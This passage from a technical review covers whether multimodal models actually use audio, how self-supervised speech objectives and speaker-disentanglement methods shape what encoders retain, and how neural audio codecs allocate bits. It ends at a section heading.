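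$$S = \text{Acc}_\text{original} - \text{Acc}_\text{synthetic} \qquad H = \text{Acc}_\text{transcript+original} - \text{Acc}_\text{transcript}$$

$S$ may partly reflect a difference between natural and synthetic speech, and $H$ depends on how well a model combines text with audio, so Peng and colleagues rely on results that both measures support. The table gives $S$ and $H$ in percentage points for the average of 19 open models and for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

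| Type of question | Open models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The recording as a whole, such as the speaker or emotion | 9.8, 8.0 | 27.7, 23.8 |
| Patterns within it, such as which word is stressed | 3.1, 2.7 | 26.4, 22.6 |

For questions about what someone said, the gains were close to zero for both, as they should be when the transcript is enough.

Open models can show low gains even when the information reaches the language model. In Gemma-4 12B, a simple classifier trained on an early layer correctly identified which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time. The model answered the same question correctly 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers trained it for this one question and gave it the start and end of each stretch.

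### Training models to use the audio

A higher benchmark score does not prove that a remedy made a model use the audio. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which fine-tuning on text alone raised accuracy on audio questions.

He and colleagues tried filtering the training data. They had a language model write 571,118 multiple-choice questions about recordings, with instructions to make them impossible to answer without the audio. Three audio models then answered the questions with silence in place of the recordings, and at least two of the three were right on 54.8% of them. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since if three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right 15.6% of the time.

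The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Omni on correct answers to a mixture of questions, then used reinforcement learning either on another mixture or only on questions that seemed to need audio. Using only the questions that seemed to need audio gave higher scores on MMAU (76.4% against 74.2%), MMAR (67.0% against 64.9%) and MMSU (71.7% against 69.2%). It also improved results on the benchmark questions that seemed to need audio, where more training on the mixture helped little and sometimes made results worse. The best MMAU score, 78.2%, came from training first on questions that seemed answerable without audio and then on questions that seemed to need it. However, reinforcement learning on all the data, without the first stage, scored 78.1%, so filtering added only 0.1 percentage points over this simpler method on MMAU.

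Another approach is to build questions from the audio itself. In *Audio-R1*, Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on three such tasks: finding the clip that matches another, choosing the piece that fills a gap, and putting three pieces in order. The written prompt contains no clue to the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 62.6% on MMAR and from 73.4% to 77.2% on MMAU, and three other models also improved. Supervised training on the same tasks improved benchmark results much less.

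A model could also use shortcuts on these tasks. The matching clip is an exact copy, and the wrong pieces for the gap come from other recordings, so a model could succeed by matching microphone hiss or room echo. The ordering task is less open to this shortcut because all its pieces come from one recording.

Chaubey, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTEST*, build an intervention into the reward. Their target task is to list the sounds in a long recording with their start and end times. During training, they silence parts of the recording and have the model describe the result. If the model reports a dog barking at 12 seconds in the original recording, and still reports it after that stretch has gone silent, the reward falls. For each event $j$ reported within a silenced stretch, the penalty is

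$$\chi_j = -\max_{d'} \big[\, \text{overlap}(d_j, d') \times \text{similarity}(d_j, d') \,\big]$$

where $d_j$ is the original report and $d'$ ranges over the reports from the silenced version. The penalty is greatest when the times and descriptions both match. A separate reward for correct descriptions keeps the model from avoiding penalties by reporting nothing. Chaubey and colleagues report better results than earlier methods and fewer invented sounds.

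Peng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can increase a model's use of audio. They trained small add-ons for the layers where acoustic information became harder to read out, using 103,878 questions about voices and other sounds, and measured recording gains before and after. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about patterns within a recording rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75.4%. Its $S$ on those questions rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points and its $H$ from 2.7 to 46.0, so most of the improvement depended on the original sound.

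To protect the model's other abilities, they added 16,000 questions about content and penalised changes to its answers:

$$L = L_\text{answers} + 16 \, \text{KL}(p_\text{original} \,\|\, p_\text{trained})$$

The second term grows as the trained model's answer probabilities move away from the original's. With this term, average accuracy on questions about what people said stayed within a point of the original model's. Without it, accuracy fell by 5.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 10.5 in Gemma-4 12B. The training questions covered the same formats as many benchmark tasks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

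Attempts to fix the problem without training have been less successful. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested models on conflicts between the text and the voice, then tried to strengthen the audio signal inside the models. No setting restored answers based on the audio. One method, which copies internal activity from one layer to another, also failed on the task its inventors designed it for, so its failure here is weak evidence about why the models favor the text.

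## What self-supervised objectives reward

A language model can use only the audio information that its encoder keeps. Many speech encoders, including wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, learn by self-supervision from unlabelled recordings, so their training data doesn't mark the words as relevant and the voice or the room as irrelevant. The information they keep depends on the prediction task, and seemingly minor design choices in that task can matter a good deal.

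### Picking out the true continuation

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained a network to pick out the true continuation of a recording from a set of candidates. Their method, *contrastive predictive coding* (CPC), has four steps:

1. An encoder turns the waveform into a vector $z_t$ for every 10 milliseconds.
2. A second network reads these vectors in order and summarises everything so far in a context vector $c_t$.
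3. For a moment $k$ steps ahead, the model scores the true vector and a number of false ones from elsewhere in the training data. Candidate $j$ gets the score $f_j = \exp(z_j^\top W_k c_t)$, where $W_k$ is a matrix that the model learns for that distance.
4. Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\ln \frac{f_\text{true}}{\sum_j f_j}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the true candidate. Because the model never has to reproduce the sound, it can drop any detail that doesn't help it choose the true candidate. Van den Oord and colleagues expected it to drop local noise and keep features that span many steps, such as speech sounds and intonation. But the speaker's voice, the room and the microphone change even more slowly, so they can also help the model choose.

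In contrastive training, how much speaker identity helps a network pick out the true candidate depends on which speakers the false candidates come from. Suppose there are nine false candidates, and the network's representation contains only the speaker's identity. If all nine come from other speakers, the network can score the true candidate far above the rest, which brings the loss close to 0. Training then doesn't push it to learn anything about the words. If all nine come from the true candidate's speaker, the ten scores are equal, so the true candidate gets a probability of 1/10 and the loss stays at $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the same as for guessing. In general, if $m$ of the false candidates share the speaker, the loss cannot fall below $\ln(1 + m)$ until the network learns something else.

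The 2018 paper compared several sources of false candidates. For each source, a linear classifier predicted the *phone*, or individual speech sound, from the context vector.

| False candidates | Current recording included | Current recording excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed speakers | 64.6% | 57.3% |
| Same speaker | 65.5% | 64.6% |

When all the false candidates came from the current recording, accuracy was 65.2%.

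The condition closest to the first toy case, with mixed speakers and the current recording excluded, was the worst by more than seven points. Including the current recording was enough to fix this, because it limits how much recognising the speaker can lower the loss. Each batch had eight stretches of speech with 128 vectors each. If all these vectors serve as candidates and the eight speakers differ, recognising the speaker lowers the loss from $\ln 1024 \approx 6.93$ to $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$, and any further reduction must come from something that varies within the recording. Without the current recording, recognising the speaker could lower the loss to 0.

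The table supports only part of the argument, because it measures only how well phones can be classified. A linear classifier could also identify which of 251 speakers was talking 97.4% of the time, but the paper gives that figure for one model, not for each source of false candidates. Using same-speaker candidates stops rewarding the network for keeping the voice in its representation, but the paper doesn't show that the voice was removed. The differences of about one point may be due to chance, since the paper gives a single figure per condition. Even the worst condition scored well above the 27.6% of an untrained network, so the network had not relied on the speaker alone.

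In *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) tested almost the same setup as the toy case. They drew nine false candidates from either the whole batch or the same recording. When the model predicted two steps ahead, using candidates from the same recording instead of the whole batch lowered the phone error rate from 51.3% to 47.5%. When it predicted further ahead, the reduction was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The researchers had first normalised the input for each speaker, which removes some of the differences between voices and may have weakened the effect.

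How far ahead a model predicts also matters. In the 2018 experiments, a model that predicted only up to 20 milliseconds ahead reached a phone accuracy of 28.5%, hardly better than an untrained model, while one that predicted up to 120 milliseconds ahead reached 64.6%. Neighbouring moments of speech sound so alike that a model can match them without learning much about phones.

### Predicting the next frame

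Chung and colleagues proposed a different objective, *autoregressive predictive coding*, in which the model has to produce the future sound itself. It reads a spectrogram one column, or *frame*, at a time, and after each frame $x_i$ it outputs a guess $y_i$ at the frame $n$ steps later. Training lowers the total error:

$$L = \sum_i \left| x_{i+n} - y_i \right|$$

When a model is trained to predict the audio itself, there are no false candidates, so the designers cannot make a detail useless by including it in every candidate. If a refrigerator hums in the background, a model that drops the hum will get those frequencies wrong in every frame. Dropping the pitch of the voice or the echo of the room also causes errors. The model can discard information without increasing its error only if that information is the same throughout the training data or is impossible to predict, such as the exact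 shape of random noise.

Keeping more information did not make phones harder to recognise. With a single-layer network, the autoregressive model's lowest phone error rate was 35.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best of Chung and colleagues' CPC models and 50.0% for the spectrogram. The autoregressive model also verified speakers better, with an equal error rate (EER) of 4.07% against 5.00% for CPC. Their CPC models used a simplified encoder, so the comparison may be unfair to CPC. But the results show that a representation can retain information about the speaker's voice and still be good for recognising phones.

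How easily each kind of information could be read depended on the layer. In a three-layer network trained to predict one step ahead, the first layer gave an equal error rate (EER) of 3.43% and the last gave 5.21%. Someone who needs information about the speaker's voice can therefore use the output of an early layer, even if the last layer works better for transcription.

### Predicting cluster labels

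HuBERT, the starting point for most of the remedies below, trains a network to predict labels from a fixed set instead of choosing among candidates. A clustering program first groups similar-sounding frames of speech, and each frame's group number becomes its label. The network then learns to predict the labels of frames in masked stretches of a recording from the rest of the recording. In a second round, the program clusters the output of the network's sixth layer instead of simple acoustic measurements, and training starts again with these better labels.

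Nothing makes the clustering program ignore differences between speakers. Suppose it puts the vowel "ee" in cluster 12 for high voices and cluster 31 for low ones, and the two are equally common. If a network infers from context that the masked sound is "ee" but retains nothing about the voice, its best prediction gives each cluster a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If it also retains whether the voice is high or low, the loss can fall to 0. *ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a speaker identification accuracy of up to 81.4% for HuBERT's representation.

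A single label may reveal very little about the speaker. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) grouped the output of a CPC model into 50 clusters and used a linear classifier to predict which of 40 people was speaking from one frame's cluster label. The classifier was right 3.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. But a network must predict many labels for each recording during training, and small differences between voices can add up.

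Some newer models use soft labels, which might give a frame a probability of 0.7 for one cluster, 0.2 for a second and 0.1 for a third. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which clusters get the smaller probabilities. They kept the most likely cluster and all the probability values the same, but randomly reassigned the smaller values to other clusters. In three training runs, the original labels gave a phone accuracy 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 points higher than the scrambled ones. In one run, the researchers continued training without scrambling for another 100,000 steps, and the difference was still 1.77 points.

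Only the labels differed within each run, so they must have caused the difference. However, the effect is small, and the models were trained on just 20 hours of speech. Scrambling also replaces information with noise, so the experiment shows that better labels give better representations, but not how to design labels that favour the words over the voice.

### Changing the labels and the voices

Qian and colleagues set out to do that with ContentVec, which makes three changes to HuBERT:

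- *The labels.* A voice conversion system first makes every training recording sound like the same speaker. The researchers pass the result through an existing HuBERT model and cluster its output to get the labels, so "ee" should land in the same cluster whoever said it.
- *The representation.* The network being trained receives two altered copies of each recording. The alterations scale the pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract up or down by a random factor of up to 1.4, and apply a random equaliser. An extra loss rewards the network for representing both copies alike.
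- *The predictor.* The last layers, which predict the labels and which users later discard, receive a summary of the speaker's voice from a separate network. If the labels still depend on the voice, the predictor can get that information from the summary, so the representation doesn't have to carry it.

The extra loss is contrastive, like CPC's. In its standard form, it is

$$L_\text{contrast} = -\sum_t \ln \frac{e^{\text{sim}(r_t,\, r'_t)/\kappa}}{e^{\text{sim}(r_t,\, r'_t)/\kappa} + \sum_{\tau} e^{\text{sim}(r_t,\, r_\tau)/\kappa}}$$

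where $r_t$ and $r'_t$ represent the same moment in the two copies, $r_\tau$ represents other moments in the same recording, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The false candidates therefore share the speaker, as in the second toy case, while the true one has a different-sounding voice. Here, keeping the voice actually makes the loss worse.

Much of ContentVec's benefit could have come from the extra round of training, so Qian and colleagues also retrained HuBERT the same way without the three changes. Compared with this version, ContentVec lowered speaker identification accuracy by up to 36%. It also made accents harder to recognise, which would be a drawback in programs that teach pronunciation, for example.

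An *ABX test* measures how well a representation distinguishes phones by checking, for example, whether one recording of "beg" is closer to another "beg" than to a "bag". When all three recordings came from one speaker, ContentVec's error rate was 5.13%, compared with 6.01% for retrained HuBERT. When the speakers differed, the rates were 6.32% and 7.20%. Leaving out any one of ContentVec's three changes raised its same-speaker error to between 5.62% and 5.76%, which removed more than half of its improvement over HuBERT.

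The error rates within and across speakers both fell by 0.88 points. If the gain came from ignoring the speaker, it should have been larger across speakers. The contrastive loss may also have helped by teaching the network to tell apart moments in the same recording. In a later test on harder recordings, ContentVec did show the expected pattern, with an error 0.20 points lower than ordinary HuBERT's within speakers and 1.02 points lower across them.

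That test comes from Chang, Liu and Glass (2023), in *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering*. They report that ContentVec takes 19 hours on 36 graphics processors, and they propose a method, Spin, that takes 45 minutes on one. Spin starts from a finished network and retrains only its last two layers. It alters the voice in the same way as ContentVec, then compares each frame $z$ of the original and the matching frame $\tilde z$ of the altered copy with a learned set of reference vectors $c_k$:

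$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot c_k / \tau)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(z \cdot c_{k'} / \tau)}$$

This gives the probability that the frame belongs to cluster $k$. Each version then has to predict the other's cluster:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_k \Big[ q(k \mid \tilde z) \ln p(k \mid z) + q(k \mid z) \ln p(k \mid \tilde z) \Big]$$

where $q$ is a smoothed version of $p$. The smoothing matters because a network could otherwise get a perfect score by putting every frame in the same cluster, so $q$ has to spread the frames over all of them. A second shortcut limits where Spin can be used. Matching frames have the same position in both copies, so a network that starts from scratch learns only to encode the position. Spin therefore needs a network that has already learned about speech.

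The table compares the two methods on SUPERB, a benchmark that keeps each network fixed and trains a small model on a weighted mixture of that network's layers. For finding a spoken phrase in a collection of recordings, a higher score is better. Slot filling means extracting details such as a date or a city from a spoken command.

| Network | Phone error | Word error | Keyword accuracy | Phrase search | Slot-filling error |
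|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, retrained | 5.2% | 6.5% | 96.3% | 0.089 | 25.9% |
| ContentVec | 4.9% | 5.7% | 96.4% | 0.059 | 23.6% |
| HuBERT | 5.4% | 6.4% | 96.3% | 0.074 | 25.2% |
| HuBERT with Spin | 4.4% | 6.3% | 96.5% | 0.091 | 24.3% |
| WavLM | 4.8% | 6.3% | 96.8% | 0.087 | 22.9% |
| WavLM with Spin | 4.2% | 5.9% | 96.2% | 0.088 | 24.1% |

Phone recognition improved in every case. Word error rate also fell, though hardly at all for HuBERT with Spin. ContentVec's score for finding phrases fell by a third, and WavLM did slightly worse on keywords and slot filling after Spin. Chang and colleagues' ABX results suggest that Spin made HuBERT less dependent on the speaker. On harder recordings, the ABX error fell from 3.90% to 3.00% within speakers and from 6.19% to 3.76% across speakers.

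Speaker identification accuracy from the last layer fell to about 10% with Spin. The earlier layers, which Spin leaves unchanged, still contain information about the speaker's voice, and the SUPERB models can use them. The benchmark gains therefore don't show how well a recogniser would perform using only the speaker-invariant last layer.

### Syllables and the sentence summary

Training a network to summarize whole sentences encourages it to store the speaker's voice, because the voice stays the same throughout each sentence. Komatsu and Shinozaki (2024), in *Self-Supervised Syllable Discovery Based on Speaker-Disentangled HuBERT*, found this in SD-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT whose layers learn to divide speech into syllables. SD-HuBERT learns by sorting sentences into categories it forms itself, using one summary vector per sentence. Knowing a sentence's category removed 61% of the uncertainty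 about who was speaking.

Komatsu and Shinozaki dropped the summary vector. Their student network receives speech with an altered voice and has to match, frame by frame, a teacher network's output for the original. They found that random changes, such as doubling the pitch of a woman's voice, often sounded unrealistic, so they made the alterations milder by only lowering high voices and raising low ones.

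Speaker identification accuracy fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. The F1 score for finding syllable boundaries rose from 67.5% to 70.3% because there were fewer false boundaries, although the share of real boundaries found fell from 71.0% to 67.6%. The share of a syllable's occurrences that fell in its most common cluster also dropped, from 46.2% to 44.5%, so by this measure the clusters represented syllables less consistently. The researchers changed the voices, the summary vector and the training loss together, so the gain in F1 may not all come from removing speaker information.

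Their other experiment gives clearer evidence that the prediction target matters. When the student had to match the teacher's sixth layer instead of a projection of its last, the boundary score fell from 70.3% to 30.3%. The sixth layer mostly reflects phones, while later layers reflect longer units such as words. The student trained to predict phone-sized detail did not organise its representation by syllable.

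### Subtracting the speaker

Some methods edit the network's output without changing the network. Since the voice stays roughly constant during a recording while the phones change, averaging a representation over time should mostly cancel the phones and leave the voice. Van Niekerk and colleagues confirmed this with a contrastive predictive coding (CPC) model. When they verified speakers by comparing only these averages, the equal error rate was 6.7%, against 1.6% for a network built for speaker verification.

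They then subtracted the average from every frame and scaled each dimension to the same variance. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 93.4% to 14.8%, while its phone accuracy rose slightly, from 75.7% to 77.0%. When they clustered the frames into 50 units, the ABX error across speakers fell from 8.26% to 6.56%. But a small neural network could still identify the speaker from the edited frames 89.0% of the time, compared with 99.5% before. As with the adversarially trained representations discussed earlier, a simple classifier had missed most of the remaining speaker information.

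Eta-WavLM, by Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, predicts what to subtract from a separate description of the voice. A speaker recognition network summarises each recording as a vector $d$, and the method assumes that WavLM's representation of each frame is a sum:

$$s_t = A^\top d + b + \eta_t$$

The first two terms are the part of the representation that the speaker's voice predicts, and $\eta_t$ is everything else. Ordinary least squares finds the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ that make $\eta_t$ as small as possible across a large collection of speech:

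$$\min_{A,\,b} \sum_t \left\lVert s_t - A^\top d - b \right\rVert^2$$

For a new recording, a program computes $A^\top d + b$ and subtracts it from every frame. No neural network needs retraining.

In a test with ten speakers, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 82.3% to 55.7%. Guessing would give about 10%, and Ruggiero and colleagues acknowledge that some information about the speaker remains. One possible reason is that the equation subtracts the same vector from every frame of a recording, so it cannot remove differences that affect only some sounds, such as one person's unusual "s".

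The researchers also used the edited representation for voice conversion. The word error rate of the converted speech fell from 4.56% to 3.81% with one target voice and from 5.14% to 4.64% with another. The output sounded more like the target speaker, and listeners' average rating rose from 3.84 to 4.00 out of 5 for the first voice. The researchers did not test the representation on speech recognition.

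Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested the method themselves in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* and got less favourable results. Accuracy in identifying 251 speakers fell only from 97.35% to 95.41%, and the phone error rate rose from 6.08% to 7.25%. On podcast recordings, speaker accuracy fell from 74.9% to 66.2%, but average recall for emotions also fell, from 59.7% to 55.1%. The amount of speaker information a method appears to remove evidently depends on the test. *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability* (2025) argues that the usual measures, such as speaker accuracy and word error rate, each mix several factors and cannot isolate the speaker information that remains.

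### When the words are the irrelevant detail

The design in the first toy case is right for speaker recognition. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, Lepage and Dehak (2026) reviewed methods that learn to recognise voices without speaker labels and retrained the main ones under the same conditions. A typical method, SimCLR, takes two short segments from one recording as a true pair and segments from other recordings as the false candidates. The two segments usually contain different words, so the network has to match them by what they share, which is supposed to be the voice.

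Two segments of the same recording share a room and a microphone as well as a speaker, and a network can learn to match the room and microphone instead of the voice. The standard precaution is to add different noise and echo to each segment. SimCLR had an equal error rate of 9.05% with this precaution and 23.11% without it. A network trained with speaker labels did slightly better without the added noise and echo (2.33% against 2.95%). Its labels already linked different recordings of the same person, so matching rooms didn't help it identify speakers.

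Adding noise and echo solved only part of the problem. When Lepage and Dehak used speaker labels to take true pairs from different recordings of the same person, SimCLR's EER fell from 9.05% to 3.66%. The drop points to same-recording pairs as a source of error, but using labels isn't a practical fix because the method is meant to work without them. Some newer methods approximate this pairing by searching for recordings that are probably of the same person. One of them, SimCLR-SSPS, reached 2.57% with a larger network, compared with 6.41% for ordinary SimCLR on a network of the same type.

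Some false candidates may also come from the same speaker by accident. With 32,768 candidates and 5,994 speakers, this is almost certain to happen at least once, but such mistakes made up only about 0.017% of the false pairs. Removing them lowered the EER of a related method, MoCo, from 8.49% to 7.92%, while choosing better true pairs helped much more.

### Whether a general representation should discard anything

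A network built for a single purpose can drop whatever that purpose doesn't need. It's harder to decide what a general-purpose network should drop, because its makers don't know what others will use it for. Chung and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a network should keep as much information as possible. Speaker diarization, which works out who spoke when, would suffer if the network dropped information about speakers' voices. Baroudi, Bredin and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Use of Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Speaker Diarization and Separation* that researchers have rarely tested self-supervised networks on diarization, so benchmarks may understate the value of keeping that information.

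Speaker verification provides some evidence for keeping it. The lowest equal error rate (EER) in Lepage and Dehak's review, 0.99%, came from fine-tuning WavLM, a general network, on speaker labels guessed by a program. A method that did not start from a general network reached 1.06%, but the gap was wider on a harder test (2.35% for the WavLM system against 3.61%). The two systems also differ in other ways, so starting from a general network may not explain the whole gap.

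ContentVec and Spin, by contrast, achieved lower phone and word error rates, but neither removed speaker information completely, and removing more of it may have significant drawbacks. Guta and colleagues trained a system that represents each frame as 5,120 numbers, most of them zero, and assigns each number to either a linguistic part or a paralinguistic part, which covers the speaker, emotion and melody of speech. Adversarial classifiers penalise information that ends up in the wrong part.

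Adding these classifiers reduced how often the linguistic part revealed the speaker from 99.8% to 6.2%, but more than doubled its phone error rate, from 4.49% to 10.02%. When only the speaker classifier was left out, the phone error rate was low again, but the linguistic part again revealed the speaker. Together with the results for Spin and for subtracting averages, this suggests that some speaker information is easy to remove without losing much information about the words, while the rest is hard to separate from how each person pronounces them. The studies used different networks and methods, so the pattern is only suggestive.

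A model can also separate the two kinds of information instead of discarding one. Guta and colleagues combined the linguistic part of one recording with the paralinguistic part of another. A classifier then identified the second recording's speaker 98% of the time, while the phones stayed almost the same. But separation increased phone errors. Even when a classifier could use both parts, the phone error rate was 10.50%, compared with 6.00% for a version trained only to reconstruct the original representation.

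Cox and Barker (2026), in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, also found a drawback. They had a synthesiser read the same 256 sentences in each of 32 voices. They then trained a small network to split a frozen speech model's averaged output into a content half, which should match when the sentence is the same, and a speaker half, which should match when the voice is the same. The table shows the results on real recordings.

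| Network and representation | Speaker verification EER | Keyword accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, original | 36.4% | 95.7% |
| HuBERT, speaker half | 27.2% | 85.1% |
| HuBERT, content half | 42.6% | 89.7% |
| WavLM, original | 38.7% | 96.9% |
| WavLM, speaker half | 24.7% | 84.9% |
| WavLM, content half | 42.5% | 93.0% |

The speaker half verified speakers much better than the original did, even though it had learned from only 32 synthetic voices. The content half recognised keywords less well than the original. Cox and Barker suggest that learning to match whole sentences did not preserve the details of single words. The separation was also far from complete, since the speaker half still identified about 85% of the keywords.

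The split is optional and leaves the original network frozen. The same is true of subtracting averages and of Eta-WavLM, and Spin needs only a separate copy of two layers. As long as removing the voice is this easy, the makers of a general network have little reason to discard it for everyone. A developer who needs only the words can remove it later and check the effect on their task. There is more reason to discard the voice when the representation has to be small, because every detail it keeps takes up space. This happens, for example, when a program converts the representation into speech tokens, the discrete codes that a language model predicts.

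## Audio codecs and the cost of reproducing everything

An audio codec compresses a recording into a short code and turns the code back into sound. Phone calls and music streaming depend on codecs, and many speech synthesisers and spoken dialogue systems now use them to convert audio into speech tokens. What a codec learns to store in its limited space depends largely on how its training objective compares the output with the original.

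### Reconstruction error and hearing

The simplest comparison is the mean squared error between the two waveforms:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (x_n - \hat{x}_n)^2$$

A pure tone, $\sin t$, sounds the same as a copy turned upside down, $-\sin t$, because people hardly notice where in its cycle a steady tone starts. But the two differ by $2 \sin t$, and since $\sin^2 t$ averages one half, their mean squared error is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. If a codec outputs silence instead, the difference is only $\sin t$ and the error is 0.5, so by this measure silence is a better copy of the tone than the upside-down version.

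A slight delay can have the same effect. If the copy lags by an angle $\varphi$, the error is $1 - \cos \varphi$, which is worse than silence for any lag between 60° and 300°. For a tone of 1,000 Hz, 60° is a sixth of a millisecond. *Music Source Separation in the Waveform Domain* (2019) notes that timing errors are less of a problem when a network separates the instruments in a recording, since the recording contains the timing. A codec with few bits can't store the exact timing of every frequency. When it has no timing information, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible waveforms, which for a tone is silence. The hiss of an "s" is close to random, so training on squared error favours a weak, muffled version of it.

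### Spectral, perceptual and adversarial losses

A *spectral loss* compares spectrograms, using the strength of each frequency and ignoring its timing within the cycle. *SING* (2018), which describes a synthesiser of musical notes, used such a loss for this reason. The upside-down tone then has an error of zero, and silence has a large one. Developers often add up the differences for several window lengths $w$, because short windows locate clicks and long ones separate close pitches:

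$$L_\text{spec} = \sum_w \Big( \big\lVert |X_w| - |\hat{X}_w| \big\rVert + \big\lVert \ln |X_w| - \ln |\hat{X}_w| \big\rVert \Big)$$

*A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) explains that the first term mostly reflects loud components, while the second gives weight to quiet ones. Suppose a voice has a strength of 1 at one frequency and a refrigerator hum has a strength of 0.01 at another. If a codec reproduces both at half strength, the first term is 0.5 for the voice and 0.005 for the hum, but the second is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for each. Training on the second term therefore rewards a codec as much for reproducing the hum accurately as for reproducing the voice accurately. Many codecs use the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as people distinguish them, but a hum in the audible range still adds to the loss. Losses that ignore timing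 altogether can also leave audible flaws. *GOMPSNR* (2026) describes newer losses that compare timing between neighbouring points of the spectrogram.

*Perceptual losses* are meant to predict listeners' opinions. *Perceptual audio loss function for deep learning* (2017) proposed training a network to imitate PESQ scores, because squared error agrees poorly with listeners' ratings. But PESQ also only approximates listeners' judgments, and a single loud click can make its scores inaccurate. In *Data is Overrated* (2023), networks that compressed music improved most on whichever measure was used as their loss, although the perceptual losses gave more natural-sounding results.

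An *adversarial loss* comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real recordings from the codec's output. In a common version, the discriminator's score $D$ should be 1 for real recordings and 0 for the codec's output, and the codec learns to lower

$$L_\text{adv} = \big(D(\hat{x}) - 1\big)^2$$

The discriminator can easily detect a muffled "s" as fake, so the codec learns to produce a crisp one. However, this loss rewards any output that resembles real recordings, and a convincing "s" need not match the one the speaker made. Developers therefore usually add a *feature-matching* loss, which penalises differences between the discriminator's internal responses to the original and to the copy. Mimi, a codec from the research laboratory Kyutai, uses only these two kinds of reconstruction loss, according to slides on Kyutai's *Moshi*. If the discriminator responds to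 background noise, feature matching rewards the codec for reproducing it.

### How a neural codec spends its bits

*Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) divides a neural codec into three parts. An encoder turns each short frame of audio into a vector. A quantiser replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the *codebook*, and that entry's number is the token. A decoder turns the chosen entries back into sound.

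One codebook would need an enormous number of entries to describe speech precisely, so many codecs use *residual quantisation*. The first codebook gives a rough match to the vector $z$, the second approximates the remaining error, the third approximates what still remains, and so on:

$$r_0 = z, \qquad r_k = r_{k-1} - q_k, \qquad \hat{z} = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_M$$

where $q_k$ is the entry in codebook $k$ nearest to $r_{k-1}$. For a single number such as 7.3, the first codebook might offer 0, 5, 10 and 15, of which 5 is nearest. That leaves 2.3. The second offers −2, −1, 1 and 2, and choosing 2 leaves 0.3, which the third codebook can supply. Three codebooks of four entries can express 64 combinations with only 12 stored values.

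The number of bits per second is the number of tokens per second times the bits in each token:

$$\text{bits per second} = F \times M \times \log_2 K$$

for $F$ frames per second, $M$ codebooks and $K$ entries in each. *Llama-Mimi* (2025), which trains a language model on Mimi's tokens, gives Mimi's figures as 12.5 frames per second and 2,048 entries per codebook, with up to 32 codebooks. With eight codebooks, this comes to 100 tokens of 11 bits, or 1,100 bits per second, which matches the rate that Kyutai (2024) publishes. An uncompressed recording with 24,000 16-bit samples a second takes 384,000.

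For a language model, the number of tokens matters as well as the number of bits. A minute of speech contains about 150 words but 6,000 of these tokens, so a model that predicts one token at a time needs 6,000 steps.

### What noise does to the tokens

Suppose a codec needs 512 codes to describe speech in a quiet room. In a café, the background might be in any of four states at a given moment, regardless of what the speaker is saying. To record both, the codec needs $512 \times 4 = 2{,}048$ codes, so 2 of each token's 11 bits go to the café. The uncertainty about the next token also splits into two parts:

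$$H(\text{speech}, \text{noise} \mid \text{past}) = H(\text{speech} \mid \text{past}) + H(\text{noise} \mid \text{past})$$

If the noise is unpredictable, the second term is 2 bits, and a language model cannot remove it however long it trains. A microphone's effect on the sound stays the same, so a language model can infer it from the first few tokens, but a codec that describes each frame separately may use bits on it in every frame.

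In *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) measured how noise affects 13 systems that turn speech into tokens. They added noise as loud as the speech and compared the tokens for the clean and noisy versions of each recording. In the 12 systems that can turn tokens back into sound, the noise changed most of the tokens. The average number of edits needed to convert one sequence into the other was 66% to 100% of the clean sequence's length, depending on the system.

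The effect on predictability depended on the type of noise. For codecs with residual quantisation, real noise, such as that from cafeterias and buses, raised the uncertainty about the next token, given the current one, by 0.63 bits on average. White noise, a steady hiss, lowered it by 1.31 bits and reduced the share of codes in use by 40 percentage points. The hiss probably drowned out the speech, so that many different sounds received the same few codes. Such tokens are easy to predict because they contain less of what the person said.

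These figures cover only the first codebook of each residual codec. For codecs with one large codebook, uncertainty rose with both kinds of noise, but this may partly reflect how often each code occurs in the sample. With tens of thousands of codes and only ten hours of speech, most codes occur too rarely for the sample to include every code that could follow them. When noise causes the speech to be encoded with fewer codes, each one occurs more often and so appears to have more possible successors.

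### Acoustic tokens, semantic tokens and hybrids

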